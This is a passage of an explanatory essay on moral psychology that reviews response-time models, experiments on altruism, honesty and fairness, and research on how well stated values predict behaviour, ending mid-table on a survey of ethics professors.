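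The cautious man is harder for the friends to judge, because he favours going home as strongly as the decided man does but takes as long as the torn man. They could tell him from the torn man only by watching many similar decisions, in which the torn man would go against his own preference four times in ten and the cautious man almost never. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) proves more generally that if someone's decisions follow a drift-diffusion model, his choice frequencies and average response times together determine both how much he values the options and where his bounds are.

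The drift also reflects only the balance of his motives, so it will be close to zero whether he badly wants the money and badly wants the stranger to live, or hardly cares about either. People can take a long time to choose between two brands of jam even when they care little about the choice. Such indifference is unlikely when a fortune and a life are at stake, but the motive competing with the money could still be fear or squeamishness rather than concern for the stranger.

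A long pause also doesn't show which option he favoured. *Integrated Ising Model with global inhibition for decision making* (2024) notes that in this simple version of the model, the favoured and unfavoured choices take equally long on average. A long pause mainly makes his choice a less reliable guide to what he wanted overall, because people whose motives are nearly balanced often choose the option they favour less.

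Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found that they could use response times to rank people who had all chosen the same option by how strongly they preferred it, and to help predict who would later reverse their choice.

In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) showed observers how long other people took to make decisions, but not what they chose. The observers still learned those people's social preferences and predicted their later choices accurately. This is possible if the observer knows what the options were. For example, someone who decides quickly whether to help when it costs £1 or £50, but slowly when it costs £10, is probably close to indifferent at £10.

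### What choices and times reveal together

The drift-diffusion model makes specific assumptions about noise, and these may be wrong. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove results that need fewer assumptions. They consider someone who faces the same two options many times and doesn't always choose the same one. Each time, one option seems better to him by some amount, and he takes it. They assume that he chooses faster when this amount is larger, but they assume nothing about how the amounts vary from one occasion to the next.

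We can't tell which option someone prefers on average if we know only how often they choose each one. Suppose a man finds 100 wallets, keeps 60 and returns 40. He may still prefer returning them on average, if he was only slightly inclined to keep the 60 but felt very strongly about returning the 40.

His response times may settle the matter. We could count the wallets he decided to keep within one second and those he decided to return within one second, then do the same for two seconds, three seconds and so on. If he has kept at least as many as he has returned at every cutoff, he prefers keeping them, or is at worst indifferent. In symbols, let p be the probability that he chooses x rather than y, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the proportions of his x choices and y choices that he makes by time t. Then he likes x at least as much as y if

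p · Fx(t) ≥ (1 − p) · Fy(t) for every t.

This works because quick choices come from strong inclinations. If the wallets he keeps within any given decision time are at least as many as those he returns, then strong inclinations to return wallets are no more common than equally strong inclinations to keep them, so his average inclination cannot favour returning them. If he returned 40 wallets quickly and kept 60 slowly, he would have returned more in the quick decisions but kept more overall. The condition would then fail in both directions, and we could not use the theorem to work out which he prefers.

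With more assumptions, one can infer more from response times. If the amounts vary symmetrically around their average, choice frequencies are enough to show which of two options someone prefers, and response times can show preferences between options the person has never compared. For example, if a donor is slow to choose a hospital over a cat shelter but quick to choose the same hospital over an opera house, she probably prefers the shelter to the opera house. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a precise test has to compare particular percentiles of her response times, which depend on how often she makes each choice. Comparing averages can give the wrong answer. If the amounts also vary in the same way for every pair of options, one can calculate how often she would choose the shelter over the opera house.

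They also show that if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes, the test with cutoffs always identifies the option they prefer. The test does not require assuming that the model is true.

But the man with the gun decides only once, and the theorems apply only to many response times, from either one person or a large group. Response times from a group reveal its average preference, not that of any one member. In either case, they reveal only the preference, not whether it comes from pity or squeamishness.

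### Are quick choices more genuine?

Some researchers also infer that quick choices come from intuition and slow ones from deliberation. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster contributed more to a common pool. They took this as a sign that people are intuitively cooperative and become selfish when they stop to calculate. If so, the friends might think a slow refusal shows that a kind impulse survived a selfish calculation.

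*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) showed that such a result can depend on the price of generosity. In the experiment, people in groups of four each received 40 units of money and decided how much to contribute. For every unit contributed, each member of the group got back 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the version. The same 175 students played all three versions.

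| Each member's return per unit contributed | Average contribution, faster half | Average contribution, slower half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

The difference in the middle row could easily be chance. In the other two rows, quick deciders were more selfish when generosity was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. Most of the students probably found it easy to keep their money when contributing did little good, and easy to contribute when it cost them almost nothing. That seems more likely than that they were intuitively selfish in one game and intuitively generous in the other.

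Krajbich and colleagues found the same thing when 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices were about 0.3 seconds faster on average. But the difference was smaller in people who chose generously more often, and it tended to reverse in those who were generous most of the time. After the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred one division to the other, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

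Rand himself co-wrote a paper that moved away from treating speed as a sign of intuition. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, report seven studies in which people could help others at a cost to themselves. People who gave a middling amount took longer to decide than those who were very selfish or very generous. Making people feel more conflicted slowed their decisions and made the amounts they gave less extreme. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but had no effect on how conflicted they felt.

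These studies give the friends some support, because they show that conflict between self-interest and concern for others slows people down. But the conflict depends partly on the setting. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reports that people cooperate faster than they defect when those around them cooperate, and defect faster when those around them do not, so the same person may cheat more slowly among honest people than among people who cheat.

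Researchers can study decisions about killing only through imaginary cases. One popular theory holds that people first feel an emotional aversion to killing one person to save several, and that those who accept the killing take longer because they have to override this aversion. Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, asked 91 students about such dilemmas. When the killing was close and personal, those who accepted it took 4.2 seconds on average and those who rejected it took 3.6. But this difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the killing. When Koop left these out, both answers took about 4.2 seconds.

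Koop also tracked the students' mouse movements as they answered. If those who said yes had first been repelled, their cursors should have headed for "no" before turning towards "yes". This didn't happen in that experiment or in a second one with more carefully designed dilemmas. So a slow "yes" is not good evidence that someone has overcome their conscience.

The evidence is mixed on whether the friends could find out what the man is really like by giving him no time to think. Encouraging intuition made people more cooperative in the studies by Evans and colleagues, but in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a preregistered experiment with 1,500 people, time pressure had no effect on a simple choice between a selfish and a generous division of money. The man may also not understand a choice he has to make in one second.

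### Other reasons to be slow

People also differ in how much speed they will sacrifice for accuracy, as Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) discuss in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*. A man who is slow to make small choices, such as what to eat, will probably also be slow to decide about a murder, whatever his motives. The friends should therefore compare his pause with how long he usually takes over decisions, rather than with how long they would have taken.

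Critcher and colleagues point out that someone may also be slow because the moral implications of a choice are not yet clear to him. People who have thought about an issue for years, they note, may be unfairly suspicious of someone meeting it for the first time. They add that a quick decision can be misleading too, since a person may not have understood the choice, or may do the right thing quickly because he isn't tempted to do anything else.

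The doubt may also be purely practical. Pamela might have decided immediately to refuse, then spent three days looking for another job before she told her employer. The man with the gun might have wondered whether he had the right stranger, or whether the money would arrive. If a practical worry explains his pause, he should stop hesitating once somebody settles it. If he learns that the money is already in his account and that he can keep it only if he fires, but he still stands there aiming, his friends can be more confident that he is torn.

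Even then, what his friends learn depends on whether he fires. If he fires after a long pause, the pause is some evidence that he had a motive not to, which they could not have learned from the shot alone. If he goes home instead, they already know that something held him back, and the long pause suggests that it only narrowly outweighed the money. He might then have fired for a larger sum, and knowing how much larger would help them judge how much he cares about not killing.

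## How do experiments tell a moral motive from self-interest?

Researchers usually start with two motives that lead to the same behaviour, then look for a situation in which only one of them would. The friends of the man with the gun can't put him back in front of the stranger and offer him a larger sum, but researchers can do something similar with volunteers, using smaller sums and milder harms.

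In-Mind's *Altruism* uses grades to illustrate the method. A student who takes a great interest in her teacher's subject may enjoy it or want a good grade. If she loses interest once the grades are in, she was probably after the grade. If she stays just as interested, the grade can't have been her only reason.

Even then, she may be hoping for a reference rather than enjoying the subject. Most of the experiments have this weakness. They test a moral motive against one selfish motive, and critics can usually think of another that predicts the same result.

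### Leaving or helping

Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing whether empathy makes people altruistic. He defines empathy as warm feelings for someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling alarmed, upset or uneasy yourself. People who feel empathy tend to help more, but they may do so only to end the unpleasant experience of watching someone suffer.

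Batson reasoned that people who see someone suffering and only want to stop feeling bad themselves will leave if leaving is easy. People who want the suffering to end gain nothing by leaving, because it will continue after they go.

In a 1981 experiment, Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 44 students watch a woman called Elaine on what they thought was closed-circuit television. Elaine, who was acting, appeared to get electric shocks while she worked on a task. She reacted badly and said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students could go home if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more rounds.

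The researchers also showed the students a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Half saw answers much like their own, which should have increased their empathy, and half saw very different ones. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

| | Free to go home | Must keep watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elaine seems different from the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar to the student | 91% | 82% |

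Most students who had little in common with Elaine went home when they could, while most of those who were like her helped whether or not they could leave. That is hard to explain if they only wanted to end their own discomfort. Each percentage comes from just 11 students, so the 18% is two people. But Batson's group found the same pattern in several further experiments.

The pattern disappeared, as Batson's team had predicted, when they described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if they could. This doesn't refute Batson, because fear of pain can outweigh an altruistic motive, but it does suggest that the motive was not very strong.

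But going home may not end a person's discomfort, just as staying on the coach would not have given Lincoln peace of mind about the piglets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* makes a similar point about someone who leaves his mother in grave distress. If the students who were like Elaine expected to keep thinking about her after they left, helping was the best way to relieve their own feelings, even when they were free to go.

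In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested whether people who feel empathy help only to relieve their own distress. They varied how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. Even when people expected this to be easy, those who felt more empathy were more likely to help.

### Other selfish reasons to help

People may also help because they worry about what others will think. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from "Janet", a lonely student. They asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to read the notes objectively. The students then received an unexpected invitation to spend time with her. Some believed that Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused, while others believed that nobody would know.

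Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the others did, even when they could refuse in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some of them may have believed God was watching, in which case they would not have thought a refusal was secret, even with sealed envelopes.

A more serious problem is that the result has only partly held up. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the experiment with 280 students. Neither the instruction to imagine the stranger's feelings nor the secrecy significantly changed how much the students helped. Students who felt more empathy did help more, and the researchers call the replication partially successful.

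But this correlation is weaker evidence than the original result, because people who feel a lot of empathy may differ from others in many ways. Fultz and Batson induced empathy themselves, so they could draw conclusions about its effects. An earlier online study of 680 people supported the link between empathy and helping more clearly.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another selfish motive in *Empathy-based helping* (1987). Empathy for a victim makes people sad, and they may help to cheer themselves up. To test this, the researchers gave volunteers a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would believe that helping couldn't improve it. People who want the victim's suffering to end would still help. These volunteers felt a lot of empathy but were not helpful.

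Batson's group thought that Cialdini's procedure had distracted people from the victim. In two experiments published in 1989, they told some volunteers to expect something that would lift their mood whether or not they helped. Volunteers who felt empathy still helped. Mark Schaller and Cialdini had used a similar design the year before and reported support for their own view, but they admitted that the support was weak. Overall, the evidence seems to favour Batson on this point.

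Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, object to Batson's whole strategy, which was to rule out fear of disapproval in one situation, guilt in another and sadness in a third. People could have been selfish in all three, because someone with no disapproval to fear may still help out of guilt.

They suggest that people help someone they feel "oneness" with because they see something of themselves in that person. In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students rated their empathy and said how much they would help, from doing nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how far they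 would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

The amount of help correlated at 0.45 with empathy and 0.76 with oneness. Oneness explained 30% of the variation in helping beyond what the other measures explained, and empathy explained less than 0.5%.

These students only imagined helping. Oneness also doesn't clearly make helping selfish. A woman who takes in her sister because they are close may still want her sister to have a home for her sister's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who choose overlapping circles don't believe they are literally the other person, which would be a delusion. Batson and colleagues also ran two experiments that avoided what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's methods, and found that empathy did affect helping.

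Everything above concerns altruism. Batson was more doubtful about moral principle as a motive. He wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that people ever uphold a moral principle as an end in itself, and his own experiments with coins had given him some reason for doubt.

### Winning the toss

In 1997 Batson and colleagues asked students to assign one task to themselves and another to a student they would not meet. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered no reward. The researchers told the students that most people thought it fairest to give both students an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. They then provided a coin and left each student alone to decide.

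Someone who wants to be fair will flip the coin and accept the result, while someone who only wants to appear fair will flip it and take the better task whatever the result. Ten of the 20 students flipped the coin, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%.

Nobody watched the coin flips, so we can't tell which of the nine had really won. Some may have flipped again until they liked the result, or decided afterwards which side meant what. In 1999 the researchers labelled the two sides of the coin, but most of the students who flipped it still took the better task. But when students sat in front of a mirror, about half of those who flipped the coin took the better task, as expected by chance.

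The mirror didn't let anybody else see what the students were doing, so it shouldn't have mattered to people who cared only about their reputation. The students seem to have had a standard of fairness that they could ignore as long as they didn't examine their own behaviour too closely.

Some students may have flipped the coin intending to accept the result, then given in to temptation when they lost. This would be weakness of will rather than hypocrisy, but it would also produce nine winners out of ten. An experiment could test this by letting students ask someone else to flip the coin and assign the tasks. A student who meant to be fair would have no reason to refuse, but one who only wanted to look fair would prefer to do it herself.

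### Dictators who don't ask

Economists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger. The dictator has no obvious selfish reason to give anything. In 2011 Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average.

They may not have been acting on the kind of empathy that Batson studied, though. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy does not Affect Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game Behavior*, Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2018) report that making people feel empathy didn't change how they played a dictator game for real money. This isn't a close test of Batson's theory, because the stranger in a dictator game usually has no particular need for help.

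In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tried to separate concern for a stranger from a wish not to feel selfish. Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators knew both people's payoffs, 74% chose B.

Other dictators knew only that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5. The stranger's payments were either the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both people. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button for free.

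Dictators who would give up a dollar for the stranger's sake have a good reason to click to see the stranger's payments, but those who would do so only to avoid feeling selfish have a reason not to, because without knowing, they can take the $6 and hope the stranger does well too. 44% of dictators didn't click. When the stranger's payments were the same as before, only 38% of dictators chose B.

The 74% and the 38% each come from fewer than 20 people, but other researchers have repeated the design many times. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When people could easily find out how their choice would affect someone else, 40% avoided doing so. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the researchers gave people the information.

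In the original experiment, dictators stayed ignorant unless they clicked, so some may have stayed ignorant because they were lazy or weren't paying attention. Zachary Grossman reported in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance.

Laziness probably isn't the whole explanation, because Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to learn the consequences were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who learned them automatically. This makes sense if some people avoid the facts when they can and are generous only when they can't. These dictators seem to want an excuse to be selfish, whereas people who buy a candle for charity may want an excuse to be generous.

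Others will pay to avoid the situation altogether. In a 2006 experiment by Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, dictators decided how to divide $10, and the researchers then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger hearing about the game. Someone who wants money should keep the $10, and someone who wants to help could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. About a third took the $9 and left, apparently giving up a dollar so that nobody would be disappointed in them.

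### Giving when one could take

In 2007, John List changed the game in a different way. Each player had $5, and the dictator received another $5 to divide. When dictators could only give money or keep it, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to $5, 10% did. Nicholas Bardsley published similar findings in 2008.

If a dictator gives $1 because he wants the other player to have another dollar, adding an option to take money, which he would not have used, shouldn't change his decision. But keeping everything is the meanest choice in the ordinary game, while it is fairly decent in List's versions that allow taking. Many dictators seem to have been trying to avoid being mean rather than to give the other player a particular amount.

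Bardsley suspected that giving in these games is largely a product of the experiment. If the only thing volunteers can do is give money away, they may conclude that they are supposed to give some.

However, dictators who cared only about money would have taken as much as they could. In another of List's versions, both players worked for their money first, and about two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took anything. They may have thought it wrong to take what someone else had earned. That would be a moral motive too, but an observer who looked only for generosity would miss it.

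### Honesty when nobody can check

In die-roll experiments, a volunteer rolls a die in private and reports the number, and some numbers pay more than others. Only the researchers lose money when someone lies. Nobody can catch a liar, so someone who cares only about money should always report the number that pays most. If everyone is honest, each number should be reported about one time in six.

In Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi's version, published in 2013, 35% of people reported the best-paid number, about twice as many as chance would produce but far from everyone.

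In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, with over 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. Suppose a die pays £1 for a one, £2 for a two and so on up to £6. Honest people would earn £3.50 on average and complete liars would earn £6, while people like those in the studies would earn about £4.10. Raising the stakes made little difference.

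Part of this honesty may come from wanting to look honest. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, 27% of people reported the second-best number, which is also more than chance would produce. Some of them must have lied but passed up the largest payment, probably because a slightly lower number looks less suspicious. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to compare the possible explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

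In a study published in 2019, Alain Cohn and colleagues tested honesty outside the laboratory. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other places in 355 cities across 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each transparent wallet held a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's e-mail address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

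Employees wrote to the owner in 51% of cases when the wallet contained money and 40% when it didn't, although one might expect the money to tempt them to keep it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94. They asked members of the American public and a group of economists to predict the results.

| Money in the wallet | Employees who wrote to the owner | Public's forecast | Economists' forecast |
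| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| About $13 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| About $94 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

People became more honest as the amount increased, whereas the public had expected them to become less honest and the economists had expected little difference. The public's mistake resembles that of the students who overestimated how much a payment would matter to blood donors.

The key was valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else. When the researchers left it out of wallets that contained money, employees were about 9 percentage points less likely to write to the owner. Some of them therefore seem to have been thinking of the owner.

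Concern for the owner doesn't so easily explain why people were more likely to return a wallet with more money in it. With $94 in the wallet, the owner's possible loss and the employee's possible gain both rise by the same amount. In a survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Many employees may have returned the larger sum because they didn't want to think of themselves as thieves.

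The employees were also at work, so dealing with lost property may have been part of their job, and a coworker might have noticed a theft. Cohn and colleagues found little sign that security cameras or the presence of coworkers mattered.

Counting e-mails can also underestimate honesty. When Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023, only about a quarter of employees wrote to the owner, but the researchers could recover more than three-quarters of the wallets. Many employees had evidently kept them safe and waited for the owner to come back.

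### What people charge for hurting a stranger

In 2014 Molly Crockett and colleagues measured how much money people would give up to avoid harming someone. They put volunteers in anonymous pairs and adjusted the electric shocks to each person's pain threshold. One member of the pair, the decider, repeatedly chose between a smaller sum with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The decider always received the money, but the shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the other person in the rest. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

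They described each decider's preferences with a simple model. The value of accepting extra shocks in return for extra money is

V = (1 − k)m − ks

where m is the extra money in pounds, s is the number of extra shocks, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the decider minds the shocks. If k is 0, she cares only about the money. If k is 1, no amount of money would make her accept a single extra shock.

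Suppose k is 0.2 and the offer involves 10 extra shocks. She is indifferent when V is zero, which means 0.8m = 0.2 × 10. So m is £2.50, or 25p a shock. In general, her price for a shock is k/(1 − k) pounds.

The model also treats the decider as noisily rational. The probability that she accepts an offer is

1/(1 + exp(−γV))

where γ is larger for more consistent people. If γ is 1, she accepts £2.50 for the 10 shocks half the time, £5 about 88% of the time and £2 about 40% of the time. A single choice therefore reveals little about k, but the researchers could estimate it from a long series.

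People gave up about 40p on average to spare a stranger a shock, and about 20p to spare themselves one. These amounts correspond to a k of about 0.29 for the stranger and 0.17 for themselves. If people had cared only about themselves, they would have given up nothing to spare the stranger.

It would be surprising if people cared more about a stranger's pain than about their own. The participants may have been cautious because they knew how much the shocks hurt them but could only guess how much the shocks hurt someone else. Or they may not have wanted to make money from another person's pain.

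Lukas Volz and colleagues investigated this in 2017 by varying who received the money as well as who received the shocks. They confirmed that people would give up their own money to spare a stranger pain. But the same people were very reluctant to take shocks so that the stranger could earn money, which they should have been willing to do if they simply valued the stranger's welfare above their own.

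Crockett's deciders may therefore have been averse to profiting from harm, rather than unusually generous. That is still relevant to the man with the gun, since the offer in his case was also money for harming someone. But his friends can't work out from these prices how much he would want for a killing, because there is no reason to expect that sum to be some multiple of 40p.

### Guilt or concern?

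A decider who gives up 40p may want the stranger not to suffer, or may just want to avoid guilt. Keeping the choice secret doesn't help separate these motives, because people can feel guilty about things nobody else knows about.

In 1988, Batson and colleagues tried to separate moral motives from self-interest by giving people good excuses not to help. Someone who only wants to avoid guilt should help less when she has a good excuse, but someone who wants to relieve the victim's need should not, because the excuse does nothing for the victim. In one experiment, the researchers asked students to give some of their time to a young woman in need, and showed them how seven other people had responded. Students who felt little empathy helped less when most of the seven had refused, but students who felt a lot of empathy showed no such drop.

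In another experiment, students could volunteer to take someone else's electric shocks, but they had to pass a test first. The researchers told some of them that most people passed it and others that most people failed. If the test is very hard, a student can volunteer, make little effort, and blame the test when she fails. When students thought the test was hard, those with little empathy did worse on it, while those with a lot of empathy did better, as if they really wanted to qualify for the shocks.

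The excuse in these experiments works only on someone who accepts it. A student with a strict conscience would feel guilty about not trying on the test, so she would try as hard as a student who cared about the victim. The results are good evidence that students weren't acting to avoid the kind of guilt people can easily talk themselves out of, but they could still have been acting to avoid a stricter kind.

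The other designs also separate some motives and leave others mixed together.

| Design | Motives it helps to separate | Motives it still confuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An easy exit | Ending someone's suffering; escaping one's own distress | Concern; strict guilt; following a rule |
| A private coin toss | Being fair; appearing fair | Hypocrisy; weakness of will |
| Avoidable information | Concern for the result; not wanting to feel selfish | Looking for an excuse; laziness |
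| A chance to take money | Wanting the other person to have more; not wanting to be mean | Respect for property; fear of looking greedy |
| A private die roll | Honesty; greed | Principle; wanting to think oneself honest |
| A key in a lost wallet | Concern for the owner; honesty about money | Concern; guilt about the owner's loss |
| A price for shocks | Indifference to harming someone; reluctance to do it | Concern; guilt; dislike of profiting from harm |

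Confusing guilt with concern matters less if the question is only whether someone has any moral motivation. Guilt usually involves a moral judgement, so a person who acts to avoid guilt is arguably moved by that judgement, even if her goal is to feel better.

Her motive matters more for predicting what she will do next. Someone who cares about the stranger has a reason to click the button and find out what her choice will do to him, while someone who only fears guilt may prefer not to know. If only the prospect of guilt stopped the man with the gun, he might have fired if told that the stranger deserved to die.

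## How well do stated values predict what people do?

When the man with the gun tells his friends that he has no morals, they might reasonably expect him to shoot. If people's conduct nearly always matches what they say about themselves, his friends should be surprised when he takes aim and doesn't fire. But if the two often differ, his case is ordinary and his friends were wrong to rely on his remark.

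Psychologists have studied this question for almost a century. Most of the early work was on attitudes, which are a broader category than values because a person can have an attitude to anything they like or dislike.

### The hotels that wrote back

Between 1930 and 1932, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, so he expected hotels and restaurants to turn them away. Only one of the 251 places they visited did. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the owners to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. About half replied, and 92% of those said no.

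The owners had treated the couple better than they said they would treat Chinese guests, much as the man with the gun treated the stranger better than his friends expected. This doesn't show that the owners were secretly tolerant, because turning away a paying customer costs money and is more awkward in person than by post.

The study also has serious flaws. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk or waitress who served the couple. LaPiere asked about Chinese people in general, while the staff had met two pleasant, well-dressed people travelling with a white professor. And because almost every place served them and almost every reply was a refusal, he couldn't test whether the more prejudiced owners behaved worse than the others.

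Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that psychologists have misread LaPiere. He used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so on their reading he had found a gap between people's true attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire. By that definition, an owner who always serves Chinese guests has a tolerant attitude, whatever he writes in a letter. The definition is close to Hare's view that conduct shows a person's principles, and has a similar weakness, since the owner may loathe the guests he serves. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) calls the study relatively robust but impossible to replicate today, presumably because American law now forbids such refusals.

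In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies that compared what people said with what they did. The correlations were rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero. Wicker doubted that people had stable attitudes that guided their behaviour.

### Single acts and long patterns

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied that researchers had been comparing attitudes with behaviours that don't correspond to them. A general attitude, such as approval of religion, should predict a general pattern of behaviour. It should only poorly predict whether someone goes to church next Sunday, because that also depends on the weather, the car and the children. In a 1974 study, they compared people's attitudes to religion with 100 things a religious person might do. The average correlation with any single act was below 0.2, but the correlation with the total across all 100 was above 0.6.

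The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that an attitude has a correlation of r with each of n acts, and that the acts have a correlation of c with one another. The correlation between the attitude and the total number of acts is then

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

Suppose an attitude has a correlation of 0.2 with any single act, and the acts have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. The attitude then has a correlation of 0.46 with the total of ten acts and 0.61 with the total of 100, because the accidents that affect single acts largely cancel out in the total while the influence of the attitude remains.

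Fishbein and Ajzen relied on people's own reports of what they did, so someone who liked to think of himself as religious could exaggerate both his attitude and his churchgoing. But the basic point doesn't depend on that study.

An attitude can predict a single kind of behaviour well if the question is specific enough. For a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about birth control and found out two years later whether they had used the pill. Pill use had a correlation of only 0.08 with their attitude to birth control in general, but 0.57 with their attitude to using the pill during those two years.

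"I have no morals" is a very general statement. At best, it might predict how someone behaves over many years, but it is a poor guide to how they will treat a particular stranger on a given afternoon.

### The best estimates

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, now show a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker reported. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran pooled earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies of intentions and found an average correlation with behaviour of 0.53. It isn't surprising that intentions predict behaviour better, since someone who intends to go running tomorrow has already considered obstacles such as an injury or a lack of time, which someone who merely approves of running may not have done.

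Part of the correlation between intentions and behaviour may arise because people intend to do what they already do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions. On average, raising intentions by about two-thirds of a standard deviation changed behaviour by only about one-third.

Most of these intentions had little to do with morality. Research on moral identity is more relevant. Moral identity is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a common questionnaire, people read a list of nine traits, such as honest, generous and helpful, and rate how far they agree with statements like "It would make me feel good to be a person who has these characteristics."

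In *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The correlation was about the same for helping people, behaving ethically and avoiding antisocial behaviour. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports found larger correlations, so the correlation with actual behaviour may be lower than 0.22. They conclude that moral identity predicts moral action no better than other psychological measures do, although some psychologists had hoped it would close the gap between moral judgement and action.

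Another line of research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes power, tradition, stimulation and benevolence. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared how important people considered each value with how often they did things that express it, as reported by themselves and by people who knew them. The relationship was strong for tradition and stimulation but weak for benevolence, which means caring for the people one is close to.

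Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure obscures the link between values and behaviour. Nearly everyone expects people to help their friends, so those who care little about benevolence do it too. If that is right, an observer will learn more about whether someone is kind from kind acts that nobody expects.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means at dinner

One survey illustrates a correlation of about 0.2 between stated values and behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked 573 American professors to rate regularly eating the meat of mammals on a scale from very morally bad to very morally good. Later in the survey, they asked whether the professors had eaten any at their last evening meal. Of those who rated it as bad, 27% had, compared with 47% of the others.

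Out of every 100 of these professors, about 43 think eating meat is bad, and 12 of those 43 had meat for dinner. 27 of the other 57 did too.

| | Ate meat | Didn't eat meat | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks eating meat is bad | 12 | 31 | 43 |
| Doesn't think it is bad | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

If you had to guess whether one of them ate meat, knowing nothing about her, your best guess would be that she didn't, and you would be right 61% of the time. Learning what she thinks about eating meat wouldn't change your best guess, whichever view she holds, so you would be right exactly as often.

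Inferring her opinion from her dinner is no easier, because one steak is weak evidence about her values. Before you see her plate, the probability that she thinks eating meat is bad is 43%. If there is a steak on it, the probability falls to 12 out of 39, or about 31%.

But the professors who disapproved ate meat only a little more than half as often as the rest, a difference that would add up across thousands of people. To get a rough sense of what larger correlations mean, suppose that half of all people hold some value and half act in accordance with it. If the correlation is 0.3, then 65% of those who hold the value act in accordance with it, compared with 35% of those who don't hold it. If it is 0.5, the figures are 75% and 25%.

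### Ethics professors

If thinking hard about morality helped people live by their values, ethics professors should do so better than other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They checked some of the answers against voting records from five states and against how professors had responded to emails that looked as if they came from students.

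| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
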